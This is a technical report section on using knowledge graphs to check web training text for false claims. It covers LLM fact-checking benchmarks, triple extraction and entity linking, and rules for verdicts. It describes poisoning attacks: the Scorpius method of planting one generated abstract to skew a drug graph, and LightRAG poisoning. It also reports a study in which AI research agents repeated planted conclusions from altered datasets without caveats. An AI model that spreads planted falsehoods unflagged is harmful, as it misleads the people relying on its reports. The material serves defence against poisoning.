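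The benchmark covers four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In the simplest method, the model got the fact and a short question. Two others used a more structured prompt, one with worked examples and one without. The fourth method added passages from a Google search. Shami and colleagues excluded pages that came from the graph's own sources, so no Wikipedia article served as evidence for a DBpedia fact.

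The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Each range covers all five models, and true and false facts have separate scores.

| Set | Share of facts that are true | True facts, question only | True facts, with search | False facts, question only | False facts, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 54% | 0.52–0.75 | 0.83–0.91 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.80–0.90 |
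| DBpedia | 85% | 0.56–0.85 | 0.74–0.82 | 0.29–0.36 | 0.33–0.39 |
| YAGO | 99% | 0.42–0.82 | 0.89–0.96 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.02–0.03 |

Searching the web helped a lot on FactBench but did little for false facts in the other two sets. The YAGO set contains only about 14 false facts, so even a few false alarms sharply lower the score for false facts. Mistral with search did best on YAGO's true facts, at 0.96, but its two scores imply that it caught about one of the 14 false facts and wrongly rejected around 90 true ones. False facts are also rare in a training corpus, so the same problem arises there. A majority vote among the four open models gave steadier results but did not consistently beat the best single model.

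These models are weak by the standards of late 2026. Marchesin and colleagues tested larger ones, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which are also well behind the current best. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 52% of DBpedia's true facts and 18% of its false ones. Since 85% of the facts were actually true, its estimate of the graph's accuracy was 0.85 × 0.52 + 0.15 × 0.18, or 47%. GPT-4o did about as badly on DBpedia.

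An estimate can also be nearly right by accident. On the NELL set, Llama 3.1 estimated an accuracy of 88%, close to the real 91%, even though it accepted 57% of the false facts. It also wrongly rejected some true facts, and the two kinds of error roughly cancelled out.

The models were much better at spotting facts that researchers had falsified than at spotting real errors. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 94% of the false facts in FactBench but only 65% of those in NELL. Newer models would probably do better on both, but the gap suggests that tests that create false facts by swapping one name for another may overstate how well a system would catch a person's mistakes or lies.

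### When the graph and the corpus share a source

If a planted claim gets into both the corpus and the graph, the check will count it as supported. This could happen with DBpedia because a false edit to a Wikipedia fact box, timed as Carlini and colleagues described, could end up in both. Graphs that software extracts from research papers have the same problem with medical text.

Yang and colleagues showed that very little text can change such a graph. Their graph linked drugs, diseases and genes using 3,818,528 abstracts. Standard methods then used the pattern of links to rank all the drugs by their apparent relevance to a given disease. The team first added one false link between a drug and a target disease directly to the graph, without using any text. This raised the share of drugs in the top ten for their target disease from 1.9% to 64.3%.

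A real attacker would have to get the link into the graph through a paper. The team took real abstracts and replaced the drug and disease in each with a pair that had no link in the graph. Each of four extraction tools extracted the planted link from at least 30% of these abstracts.

The full attack, called Scorpius, chose a link to plant, had ChatGPT write an abstract around it and rewrote the abstract with a biomedical language model. Adding one such abstract to the 3.8 million real ones moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. A detector based on GPT-4 missed 78.2% of the fake abstracts, but strict filtering of suspicious links weakened the attack.

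The 71.3% figure is about rankings, and a check that looks up a single triple doesn't rank anything. The 30% from the simple name swap is more relevant to that kind of check, because once a false link is in the graph, the matching claim looks supported. A check that follows paths between entities, as FAITH does, is closer to what Yang and colleagues attacked.

They also found that some graphs resist poisoning better than others. A graph made from preprints, which are not peer reviewed, was easier to poison than one of the same size made from reviewed articles. Larger graphs with more kinds of entity were harder to poison. Rare and new drugs were the easiest to promote. This is awkward for a developer, because new drugs are also where a graph made from recent papers is most likely to have facts that a curated vocabulary lacks.

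Later studies have tested similar attacks on other systems. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) covers a system that answers questions using both retrieved text and a graph. With five planted passages per target, attacks through the text succeeded on 33 of 150 targets, and attacks through the graph's relations on 22. The study calls the graph "a second attack surface rather than a second line of defense", even though it was harder to attack than the text.

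Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tried the same idea on research datasets. They placed altered copies of real datasets where AI research agents would find them, and gave the agents questions on topics such as hiring discrimination. Anthropic's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's on GPT-5.5 and Google's on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 49.56% of 450 runs, the final write-up contained the planted conclusion with no caveat. The agents flagged the manipulation in only 6%.

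In further runs, the researchers told the agents to audit where each dataset came from. No write-up from these runs repeated the planted conclusion without a caveat, but the agents still used the altered data in 40% of the runs. The best warning signs were conflicts with related datasets and simple statistical oddities.

A developer could apply similar tests to a reference graph, for instance by trusting a link only if several independent papers support it. That would stop an attack that relies on one abstract, but it would also throw out true findings that only one paper has reported.

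### Vandalism on Wikidata

Anyone can edit Wikidata directly, so an attacker doesn't need a fake paper to change it. In 2017, someone changed Bulgaria's national anthem in Wikidata to the pop song "Despacito", and iPhones gave that answer to people who asked. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wikidata gets about ten edits a second, which is too many for volunteers to check one by one.

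Since 2016, the volunteers have had help from ORES, a system that scores edits mainly on details such as who made them. Trokhymovych and colleagues built a detector that also considers the content. It turns each change, including changes to triples, into text, and a multilingual language model scores the text. A second model combines that score with information about the edit and the editor. To find 99% of the vandalism in the test data, volunteers would have to review 29% of edits with the new detector, compared with 55% with ORES. When the team published these results, the detector still needed testing with editors before Wikidata could use it.

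The test data labeled an edit as vandalism if other users had undone it. That works for "Despacito", but a plausible false date with a respectable-looking source might stay up for years and would then be labeled a good edit. The score also depends on the age of the editor's account, so a patient attacker could use an old one.

For a developer who uses Wikidata as a reference, a snapshot limited to statements that have stood unchanged for several months would be safer than the live version, because editors would have had time to undo vandalism. In *EMERGE*, Zaporojets, Daza and colleagues (2025) made a dataset from Wikidata's history and applied a milder version of this rule, discarding changes that editors had quickly reversed. However, waiting leaves the graph further behind events.

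### Facts that change

An outdated graph will contradict true news. The EMERGE dataset pairs 233,000 Wikipedia passages with the corresponding changes to Wikidata, across yearly snapshots from 2019 to 2025. Based on one passage from January 2024, Wikidata should no longer list Ron Rivera as the current coach of the Washington Commanders, an American football team. Zaporojets and colleagues found that existing tools for extracting facts from text are not designed to retire old triples like this one, but a method that could consult the current graph was able to.

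Training corpora also cause the opposite problem, because they contain pages from many years. An article from 2022 that names Rivera as the coach was correct at the time but conflicts with an up-to-date graph. To avoid flagging it, the check needs to compare the article with the facts that held when it was published, which requires start and end dates in the graph. For building regulations, the LightRAG study similarly recommends giving each entry a commencement date and using the graph to work out which version of a rule applies, instead of using it to look for contradictions.

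### Disputed facts

Sources disagree on some questions, and no later update will settle them. Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, and few governments recognise the annexation. Yet Natural Earth, a free map dataset that many mapping tools rely on, lists Russia as the sovereign state there. In an opinion piece, *Why AI believes Crimea is Russian*, the software engineer Ivan Dobrovolsky traced the effects of this entry, which he found next to a standard code that identifies Crimea as part of Ukraine. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all drew him maps showing Crimea as Russian.

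Natural Earth is a table of places and borders, but its entry for a country's territory works much like a triple in a general knowledge graph. A check that used Natural Earth as the authority would mark "Crimea is part of Ukraine" as false.

In *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, Lautman presents the entry as part of a deliberate Russian campaign. A simpler explanation is Natural Earth's *Disputed boundaries policy*. Since 2009, the project has drawn borders according to who controls the territory, whatever the legal claims. It marks areas with competing claims as disputed, and in 2021 it added ready-made country files for 31 viewpoints. But these files exist only at high resolution, so a map made from the smaller files shows Crimea as part of Russia (Heiss, 2025).

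A check that instead treated Crimea as simply Ukrainian could flag hundreds of thousands of web pages, few of them written as propaganda. Dobrovolsky also searched C4, a public training corpus, and found 34.1 million documents that mention Crimea. Almost 900,000 of them gave it a Russian address or used the Russian name for the region. About 95% of these came from everyday sites such as hotels, banks and weather services.

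Some projects record both positions. OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit, assigns Crimea to both countries, and users were still arguing about this in June 2026. Wikidata has a more detailed system. Each value can have references, along with qualifiers that add details such as dates. It also has one of three ranks, which Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* gives as preferred, normal and deprecated. If there is a consensus, Wikidata asks editors to mark that value as preferred and to add other views as extra values with their own sources. An invented entry for a disputed region might look like this:

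```
Region X -- country --> State A
    rank: preferred     reference: UN resolution

Region X -- country --> State B
    rank: normal        reference: law passed by State B
    qualifier: start date 2014

Region X -- country --> State C
    rank: deprecated    reason: no other source confirms it
```

Whether this helps depends on how the check queries the graph. The simplest Wikidata queries return only the highest-ranked values, which here would leave State A as the single answer. A check that also fetches the other values could return "disputed" and show the source for each side. Deprecated values, which Wikidata omits by default, could also be useful, because a corpus sentence that matches a value editors have rejected for a stated reason is better evidence of a falsehood than a gap in the graph.

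Editors do not always use the ranks as intended. A user of Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikidata's developers track problems, reports that newcomers often overlook ranks or delete a wrong value instead of deprecating it. According to another comment there, the normal rank covers both outdated facts and minority views. A program therefore can't tell the two apart by rank, and has to look for an end date or check who the source is.

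## Turning text into statements that can be looked up

Before the lookup, the author's wording has to be matched to one of the graph's relations. This can change what a sentence means, as can claim extraction and entity linking. If the meaning changes, the later steps work from the changed version.

### Six sentences as triples

Here is an invented paragraph of the kind that a health website might publish:

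> Aspirin helps with tension headaches in adults, usually at 300 to 900 mg a dose. It does not cure migraine but may shorten an attack. One wellness blog falsely claims that aspirin "cures shingles in two days". In 1986, British regulators advised parents not to give aspirin to children under 12 because of a possible link with Reye's syndrome, a rare disease of the brain and liver.

A crude extractor that takes one sentence at a time might produce these triples:

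| Sentence | Triple | What the triple loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (aspirin, helps with, tension headaches) | The dose, and the limit to adults |
| 2 | (it, cure, migraine) | The word "not", and what "it" refers to |
| 3 | (it, shorten, attack) | The hedge "may", and what kind of attack |
| 4 | (aspirin, cures, shingles) | The blog as the source, and the author's rejection |
| 5 | (British regulators, advised, parents) | The advice itself, the age limit and the date |
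| 6 | (reason, was, link with Reye's syndrome) | Aspirin, the children and the word "possible" |

The author wrote nothing false, yet the fourth triple is a medical falsehood. The second becomes one as soon as software replaces "it" with "aspirin". A more careful extractor would keep a longer record for each claim, such as this one for the fourth sentence:

```
claim:          (aspirin, cures, shingles)
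condition:      in two days
asserted by:    a wellness blog
author's view:  rejects the claim
source text:    One wellness blog says that aspirin "cures
                shingles in two days", which is nonsense.
```

The best language models of late 2026 would very probably fill in this record correctly. But a training corpus has billions of documents, and the cost of processing them all pushes developers towards smaller models and simpler tools.

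### Three kinds of extractor

*Wikontic* (2025) distinguishes closed extraction, which uses only the entities and relations of an existing graph, from open extraction, which takes both from the text. Open extraction keeps a phrase such as "helps with" as written until a later step matches it to a relation. According to *Data Overdose?* (2025), which covers biomedical text, a fixed list of relations reduces the risk of false relations and makes the results easier to match to a graph, but it misses any relation not on the list.

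Older open extractors parse the grammar of each sentence and apply rules to its clauses. Gashteovski, Wanner and colleagues (2019), in *OPIEC*, ran one called MinIE over all of English Wikipedia and got 341 million triples. They checked 500 by hand and found that 71% correctly represented the sentence. MinIE can mistake a title for a statement, as when it turns the name of the musical *Zip Goes a Million* into (Zip, goes, a million). Personal pronouns made up 22% of all subjects and objects, because MinIE doesn't work out what "he" or "it" refers to.

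MinIE records negation, hedging and attribution in notes beside the triple. One example sentence reports that the film producer David Heyman said Kenneth Branagh would probably not play Gilderoy Lockhart. MinIE extracts the triple (Gilderoy Lockhart, be played by, Kenneth Branagh) and marks it in the notes as negative, as a possibility and as Heyman's statement. Branagh did play the part, so a check that ignored the notes would find the triple in a film database and mark the sentence as supported, even though its prediction was wrong.

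A second group of extractors consists of models trained for the task. REBEL, the best known, was trained on the introductions of Wikipedia articles paired with Wikidata facts, and it outputs triples that use Wikidata's relations. *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) compares it with other tools on technical text. REBEL extracted at least ten times as many triples as the others, partly because it used 220 relations while they had 6 to 25. Three times in the sample, it produced an entity that the text didn't mention.

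The third option is to prompt a general language model, with or without worked examples. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) describes such models as better than rules at handling paraphrase and facts spread over several sentences. But a prompted model, unlike rules, can give different outputs for the same text, and it can also invent a plausible fact. Worked examples improve precision and formatting, but the model then tends to find too many relations like those in the examples and to miss others. A developer who gives examples of drug treatments may therefore get poor extraction of side effects.

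In *LLM-based Zero-shot Triple Extraction for Automated Ontology Generation from Software Engineering Standards* (2025), a small prompted model with 7 billion parameters had higher precision than the rule-based Stanford OpenIE but found far fewer triples.

### Accuracy on recent benchmarks

*Knowledge Restoration-driven Prompt Optimization* (Jing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares extractors on three test sets. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 under the strictest setting, where the subject, relation and object must all match the answer key. The fixed prompt comes from EDC+R, an earlier method. The adapted prompt comes from the paper's own method, in which a language model rewrites the instructions as it works through the texts.

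| Extractor | WebNLG | REBEL | Wiki-NRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained models (ReGen for WebNLG, GenIE for the others) | 72.0 | 35.6 | 46.3 |
| Mistral-7B, adapted prompt | 65.4 | 44.1 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5, fixed prompt | 69.5 | 47.5 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5, adapted prompt | 72.0 | 50.4 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, adapted prompt | 74.3 | 50.5 | 67.4 |

WebNLG consists of short texts that people wrote to express given DBpedia facts. The REBEL test set, which shares its name with the model, contains the introductions of Wikipedia articles, matched to Wikidata facts through the links in the text. Wiki-NRE also pairs Wikipedia sentences with Wikidata facts. A fourth common set, SynthIE, is like WebNLG, except that a language model wrote the text. According to *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025), SynthIE covers 888 relation types and REBEL covers 1,079.

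The WebNLG and SynthIE texts were written to express a given set of facts, so almost everything in them has a counterpart in the graph, which isn't true of web pages. The REBEL texts are a little closer to web pages, and the scores on them are much lower. Part of that drop probably comes from the answer key, which contains only facts that Wikidata already had, so an extractor loses points for finding a true fact that Wikidata lacks.

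Zaporojets and colleagues avoided this problem in their EMERGE benchmark by measuring only recall. One task, finding the facts in a Wikipedia passage that are already in the graph, is close to what a check has to do. On a lenient measure that accepts close matches in meaning, GPT-5.1 found 25.8% of these facts, a smaller trained extractor called ReLiK found 21.9%, and REBEL found 12.3%.

The lookup uses the graph's own codes for both entities and the relation, so a close match isn't enough. When all three codes had to be exactly right, GPT-5.1 with search access to the graph found 19.3% of the facts and ReLiK found 16.2%. Even when its input included the correct triples, GPT-5.1 reached only 50%. Some of the facts it missed may have seemed too obvious to be worth extracting, such as that the San Francisco 49ers play American football. Still, a check can't catch a false statement that was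 never extracted, so low recall at this stage limits recall at every later stage.

These scores also barely measure how well an extractor handles negation, hedging or attribution, because the answer keys consist of facts from graphs, and nearly all of those are plain positive statements. An extractor that dropped every "not" might lose hardly any points. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that further training on negated and hedged sentences improved the results of Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, on tests of negation, and that training on both kinds together worked best. It also reports that language models still struggled with other negation benchmarks. Newer models are surely better, but a developer should test the one that will do the extraction on a few hundred negated, hedged and quoted claims from real web pages.

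### Matching names to entries

Entity linking usually has two stages. A fast search compares the name with the labels, aliases and descriptions in the graph and returns a short list of candidates. A slower step then uses the context to choose one. For example, "Michael Jordan" could be the basketball player or the computer scientist, but the words "played for the Chicago Bulls" identify him as the basketball player.

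Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2023), in *Linking Surface Facts to Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs*, tested a system that matches triples to entries in a part of Wikidata with about 5.8 million entities. The system turned each part of a triple, and each entry's label and description, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each part, it chose the entry with the closest numbers. Another model then compared the whole triple with combinations of the best candidates.

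The table shows how often the system got all three parts of a triple (subject, relation and object) right. "Ambiguous names" could refer to several entries, and "new entities" did not appear in the system's training data.

| Information used | Ambiguous names | New entities |
|---|---|---|
| The triple alone | 51.7% | 25.4% |
| The triple and its source sentence | 63.5% | 29.2% |
| With the further comparison step | 69.3% | 32.9% |

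Keeping the source sentence takes few resources, and it raised scores for ambiguous names by almost 12 points. The low scores for new entities are more worrying, because the Pravda network and similar campaigns are effective on obscure topics. These results come from small models, and a current language model would probably do better.

Synonyms need separate handling. A version of the system trained only on standard names linked 25.2% of triples correctly when the test used aliases such as "Air Jordan". Adding Wikidata's aliases to the training data raised this to 67.9% and lowered accuracy on standard names by less than two points. In medicine, UMLS already supplies many of the synonyms through the vocabularies it merges.

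Extraction also produces several names for the same entity. In *Less is More*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that graphs built by language models often had separate entries for "LLM", "LLMs", "Large Language Models" and the Spanish term. They grouped entities that might match, compared those within each group and merged the ones that were similar enough. This worked best when they grouped entities by type, comparing people only with people and places only with places. They could remove about 40% of the entities and relations, and systems using the smaller graphs answered questions better.

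A developer could merge names in the same way across a training corpus and then link each merged name once. That would save work, but a wrong merge would repeat the same linking error on every page that uses the name. Two drugs with similar names and uses would be an obvious risk.

Some names have no entry in the knowledge graph. *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) reports that specialised concepts from the energy industry could not always be matched to Wikidata or DBpedia. A linker should then return nothing, but most return the nearest entry unless someone sets a threshold. Radevski and colleagues tested whether their linker could detect when the right entry was missing. With aliases in the test data, their best method was right about 64% of the time for entities, where guessing would give 50%, and 49% of the time for relations.

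The errors also build up. On familiar entities, Radevski and colleagues linked 78.7% of subjects, 93.5% of relations and 93.1% of objects correctly, but only 70.7% of whole triples. If an extractor like MinIE gets 71% of its triples right, and a linker like this one gets 70.7% of those right, only about half would be both extracted and linked correctly. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different experiments.

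### Fitting free wording to fixed relations

People can describe a relation in many ways, while a graph has a fixed set of relations with narrow meanings. In a medical graph, "helps with" in the first aspirin sentence has to be matched to "may treat" or left unmatched. Very common words are the hardest to match. In the Wikipedia triples that Gashteovski and colleagues compared with DBpedia, "have" joined pairs of entities that DBpedia connects by 330 different relations, including author, director and writer.

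Jing and colleagues mapped each triple's relation to a known one in three steps. Software turns the triple back into a sentence and blanks out the two names, which leaves something like "___ helps with ___". A trained model scores this sentence against every known relation and keeps the five best matches. A language model then picks the one with the same meaning or returns "None". Their system creates a new relation when the result is "None", but a check against a fixed reference graph should instead record that the claim can't be looked up.

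Another approach uses the graph's facts about the entities to interpret the sentence. In an example from *OpenKI* (2019), the sentence leaves Leonardo's role in a new film unclear, but the graph shows that he is a famous actor who has rarely directed or written a film, so the system chooses the actor relation. This is sensible for building a graph but risky for checking text, because it favours the reading that agrees with the graph. The system could record a false claim that he directed the film as a harmless claim that he acted in it.

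Gashteovski, Gemulla and colleagues (2020), in *On Aligning OpenIE Extractions with Knowledge Bases*, measured how many statements fit an existing relation at all. An expert took 100 correctly extracted Wikipedia triples, all with both entities already linked, and looked for the best possible match in DBpedia:

| | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DBpedia fact could express the triple | 42% | 41% | 17% |
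| A combination of facts could express it | 66% | 20% | 14% |
| DBpedia actually held the information | 18% | 23% | 59% |

A check that tries only one fact at a time would miss statements that need a combination of facts. One example is the statement that John F. Kennedy was the grandchild of P. J. Kennedy. DBpedia has no relation for grandchildren, but two parent relations in a row have the same meaning. Another example from the study is the triple for Franz Liszt transcribing a piece for solo piano, which becomes the claim that Liszt wrote a work whose genre is piano solo.

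A partial match can hide a falsehood by dropping the part of a claim that is false. For example, one triple records that the tennis player Steffi Graf defeated Natasha Zvereva, but DBpedia can only express that they were opponents. If a page claimed that Zvereva won the match, it would be mapped to the same fact, and the check would mark the false claim as supported. A loose mapping would also miss the falsehood in the Australian bushfire posts described earlier, which lay entirely in replacing "faced legal action" with "arrested for arson".

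The 42% is probably an upper limit for ordinary web text, since the sample left out the hardest cases. Only about 30% of all the triples from Wikipedia had a recognised name, a link or an article title on both sides. If 42% of those fit a single relation, that is about 13% of all the extracted triples. Resolving pronouns would raise the figure, but blogs and forums contain far fewer facts about named things than encyclopaedias do. There seems to be no direct measurement for web text, and a developer should make one before paying for extraction at scale.

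### From extraction errors to wrong verdicts

The table shows how each kind of error affects the check. The choices in the last column reduce the errors but don't remove them.

| Error | Effect on the check | Choice that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed negation | A page that debunks a myth looks as if it spreads the myth | Store negation separately and compare the claim with its source sentence |
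| Lost attribution | The author gets the blame for a claim that the page rejects | Store who asserts the claim and whether the author accepts it |
| Lost hedge | A tentative finding becomes a flat claim | Store the degree of certainty |
| Lost date or tense | An old but correct statement contradicts the current graph | Store the page's date and any dates in the sentence |
| Lost dose or condition | A dangerous dose passes as an approved treatment | Store the condition, and don't count the claim as supported unless the graph covers it |
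| Unresolved pronoun | The check never looks up the claim | Resolve pronouns using the whole page |
| Wrong link | A true statement contradicts facts about someone else | Link with the source sentence, and return nothing if two candidates score almost the same |
| Forced relation | An exaggerated claim matches a weaker true one | Allow "no match" |

Several errors can combine in one sentence. Suppose the graph contains (aspirin, may treat, migraine) and has no relation for cures. The second sentence of the aspirin paragraph, "It does not cure migraine", is true. If the extractor drops "not" and the mapper turns "cure" into "may treat", the check finds the triple and marks the claim as supported, but for the wrong reason. If the extractor keeps "not" and the mapper makes the same mistake, the sentence seems to deny that aspirin may treat migraine. The check then reports a contradiction on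 an accurate page, so handling negation better has made the result worse because the mapping is still wrong.

Comparing each triple with its source can catch some of these mistakes before the lookup. Jing and colleagues turn each triple back into a plain sentence and have a language model judge whether the source text supports it, contradicts it or does neither. "Aspirin cures migraine" would fail if the source text were "Aspirin does not cure migraine". On Wiki-NRE, the share of triples that passed this kind of test rose from 76% with the fixed prompt to 94% with the adapted one. The adapted prompt had been tuned on the same kind of judgement, so the real improvement may be smaller. The test can't find claims that the extractor missed.

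The comparison needs the original words, so it makes sense to store them with every triple. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues point out that a language model can give the passage behind each triple, or its position in the text, which people can later use to review disputed cases. A simple program can also check that the passage occurs on the page, which would catch some invented claims.

Pronouns force a choice between precision and recall. *Towards Structured Knowledge* (2025), which used Llama 3.1 on trade agreements, found that working out what pronouns and similar expressions referred to was a major weakness. *SocraticKG* (2026) has the model turn the text into questions and answers, then discards any triple that still contains an ambiguous pronoun. Discarding these triples keeps the graph clean, which is the right priority when building one, but a check that did the same would miss a planted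 "It cures shingles" whenever the model couldn't tell what "it" was.

Attributed claims are harder to handle, because an attacker could easily evade a check that ignored them. A model may still learn the falsehood from "Many doctors say that aspirin cures shingles", even though the sentence attributes it to a source. The check should look up attributed claims too, and treat them differently only when the author clearly rejects them. On the aspirin page, the word "nonsense" is enough to show rejection. On many pages the rejection comes several paragraphs after the quotation, so the extractor needs more than the sentence containing the claim.

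The extraction prompt itself can remove information about time. The prompt in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) requires every relation to be in the present tense, so "The bracelet belonged to Jill" becomes (bracelet, belongs to, Jill). The same prompt would turn a sentence saying that Ron Rivera used to coach the Washington Commanders into an outdated claim that he still does.

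Storing the date helps only if the graph has a date to compare it with. The Wikipedia triples from the OPIEC study included Iain Duncan Smith's leadership of the Conservative Party from 2001 to 2003, but YAGO recorded only that he was affiliated with the party, without dates. Of 645,525 triples with a date as their object, only 5.6% had a subject for which YAGO held any date fact.

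## Deciding whether a statement is supported, contradicted or unknown

Once a statement is written in the graph's own codes, the simplest test is to look for that exact triple. Shi and Weninger (2015) note in *Discriminative Predicate Path Mining for Fact Checking in Knowledge Graphs* that this would be enough if the graph were complete. But real graphs have gaps, even for famous people. *No Need to Be a Know-It-All* (Qudus, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) shows a Wikidata excerpt with entries for Edith, Otto and Anne Frank but no links for the marriage or the children, although Wikipedia's text mentions the family ties. A check that treated a missing link as evidence of falsehood would reject the true statement that Edith was married to Otto.

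### What to make of a missing triple

Gaps like this are common. Gashteovski, Gemulla and colleagues compared 100 correctly extracted Wikipedia triples with DBpedia. A closed-world check would have rejected 59 of them, and an open-world check would have marked the same 59 as unknown.

A compromise is to assume that the graph is complete for only some relations. The usual version is the local closed-world assumption, which depends on whether the graph has any values for the statement's subject and relation. If it has any, the check treats them as the complete list and counts every other value as false. If it has none, the verdict is "unknown".

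This works well for places of birth but badly for teachers. The small graph shown earlier lists Carl Czerny as Liszt's teacher, but Liszt also took lessons from Antonio Salieri, and the check would mark that true statement as false. Test sets can have the same fault. In *Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking*, Shiralkar, Flammini and colleagues (2017) created false statements by pairing people with professions and nationalities they were not known to hold, but some of those people may have had a second profession that nobody had recorded. A developer should therefore choose the relations by taking about a hundred entities, finding all the right values in an outside source, and counting how often the graph has the full list.

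The check can also treat a different value in the graph as evidence, but not proof, that a statement is false. *Anomaly Detection and Classification in Knowledge Graphs* (2024) describes a feature that records whether the subject already has another object for the same relation. A classifier trained with this feature could learn that it matters a lot for birthplaces and very little for teachers.

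### Rules that produce a contradiction

The survey *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) separates methods that give a statement a plausibility score from methods that find inconsistencies through formal rules. Although all rules have exceptions, they are the better basis for the verdict "contradicted", because a person can check the verdict against the rule and the conflicting entry.

Contradictions are simplest when a relation has a single value, as with Liszt's birthplace. Before marking a birthplace as contradicted, the check has to make sure that neither the page's place nor the graph's contains the other. *Unsupervised Discovery of Corroborative Paths for Fact Validation*, by Syed, Röder and Ngonga Ngomo, gives an example in which DBpedia lists Barack Obama's birthplace as Hawaii, which is compatible with a page that gives Honolulu. Borders also change, so a check against a graph with only present-day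 borders would wrongly mark the statement that Liszt was born in Hungary as contradicted. Raiding was in Hungary when he was born there in 1811, and it is in Austria today.

Relations also limit the types of entity they can join. A city can't treat a disease, so (Vienna, may treat, headache) must be wrong. A triple like this usually comes from bad extraction or linking, because an attacker has no reason to plant it. Qudus and colleagues discarded 4,480 automatically extracted triples because their types didn't fit. A check should also discard such triples, without flagging the page they came from. Type rules can reject true triples if the graph's type labels are inconsistent. In the DBpedia data that Shi and Weninger used, Boston was labeled a "city" but Sacramento only a "settlement", so a rule that state capitals must be cities would reject Sacramento.

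Dates can show that a statement is false even when the graph's list of values is incomplete. A graph may not list all of Liszt's teachers, but Mozart can't have been one of them, because he died in 1791, twenty years before Liszt was born. However, a rule that nobody wins a prize after dying would wrongly reject Dag Hammarskjöld's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee awarded in 1961, shortly after his death.

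For medical relations that allow many values, a check needs pairs of relations that exclude each other. Suppose the graph holds (aspirin, contraindicated in, peptic ulcer), meaning that people with an ulcer should not take aspirin. A page that recommends aspirin for treating ulcers contradicts this entry. This method can fail for drugs that suit one form of a disease but not another. Carvedilol treats stable heart failure, but doctors avoid starting it when the condition has suddenly worsened. If a graph files both facts under "heart failure", the check could mark a correct recommendation of the drug as contradicted.

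A developer could turn all this into four verdicts:

1. If the graph holds the triple and no rule finds a conflict, the statement is supported.
2. If a rule finds a conflict and the graph doesn't hold the triple, the statement is contradicted. The check stores the conflicting entry with the verdict.
3. If the graph holds the triple and a rule also finds a conflict, as with carvedilol, the statement is disputed.
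4. In every other case, the statement is unknown.

If the sentence denies the triple, "supported" and "contradicted" swap. The dates and conditions in the sentence also have to fit those in the knowledge graph, or the verdict should be "unknown".

### Scoring the paths between two entities

Most statements from web text will probably come out as unknown. Path scoring tries to say more about them by measuring how closely the rest of the graph connects the subject to the object. Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues (2015), in *Computational Fact Checking from Knowledge Networks*, proposed a simple version. A path that passes through intermediate entities v scores

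1 / (1 + Σ log k(v))

where k(v) is the entity's degree, the number of statements in the graph that involve it. The statement's score is that of its best path.

The formula favours short paths through specific entities. With natural logarithms, a path through one entity of degree 10 scores 1 / (1 + 2.30), or about 0.30. A path through one entity of degree 100,000, such as a large country, scores 1 / (1 + 11.51), or about 0.08. Even a path through two entities of degree 10 scores higher, at 0.18. For the false claim that Barack Obama is a Muslim, the best path ran through very general entities such as Canada, so the claim got a low score. These scores are useful only for ranking, so a score of 0.30 doesn't mean that a claim has a 30% chance of being true.

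Ciampaglia and colleagues tested the formula on a DBpedia graph with 3 million entities and about 23 million links. They removed the links that stated the facts being tested, then scored every possible pairing, including obviously false ones such as Rome as the capital of India. A true statement scored higher than a false one 95% of the time for film directors, 98% for the spouses of US presidents, 100% for US state capitals and 95% for national capitals. The paper first gave 61% for state capitals, and Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues' *Correction* (2015) changed this to 100%.

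The formula did much worse on statements taken from Wikipedia's running text. Five people rated statements about academic degrees and institutions, and the rank correlation between their average ratings and the formula's scores was 0.17 for degrees and 0.09 for institutions, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The formula also ignores the relation, so it gives "Liszt was born in Vienna" and "Liszt died in Vienna" the same score. Any direct link between two entities scores 1, the maximum. If the graph records that aspirin is contraindicated in peptic ulcer, the false claim that aspirin treats ulcers therefore scores 1. A check has to apply the contradiction rules before it scores any paths.

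### Scores that depend on the relation

Later methods take the relation into account. Knowledge Stream, by Shiralkar and colleagues, treats the graph as a network of pipes. A link can carry more if its relation tends to appear in the same surroundings as the claimed relation, and less if it leads to an entity with many other links. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest link. The score is the sum of what all the paths carry, with a discount for paths through general entities. The average result was best with two paths. Shiralkar and colleagues also tested a simpler variant that uses only the single best path, favouring links whose relations resemble the claimed one.

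PredPath, by Shi and Weninger, learns from examples. It collects the paths between pairs that the relation joins, such as Springfield and Illinois, and between similar pairs that it doesn't, such as Chicago and Illinois. It then keeps the paths that best separate the two groups. For state capitals, the most useful path ran from the city to an organisation headquartered there, such as a state agency, and then to the state where that organisation has jurisdiction.

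Syed and colleagues' method, COPAAL, needs no labelled examples. For each kind of path, it measures how much more often than expected by chance the path and the claimed relation join the same two entities. It counts only entities of the types the relation allows.

Embedding methods such as TransE represent each entity and relation as a list of numbers instead of looking for paths. Training adjusts these numbers until, for triples in the graph, the subject's numbers plus the relation's are close to the object's. A new triple is rated plausible if its sum is also close to its object's numbers. This works less well for relations with many correct objects. Aspirin plus "may treat" has to be close to headache, fever and everything else that aspirin treats, so training pulls those conditions together. A false claim that aspirin treats a similar condition may then look plausible.

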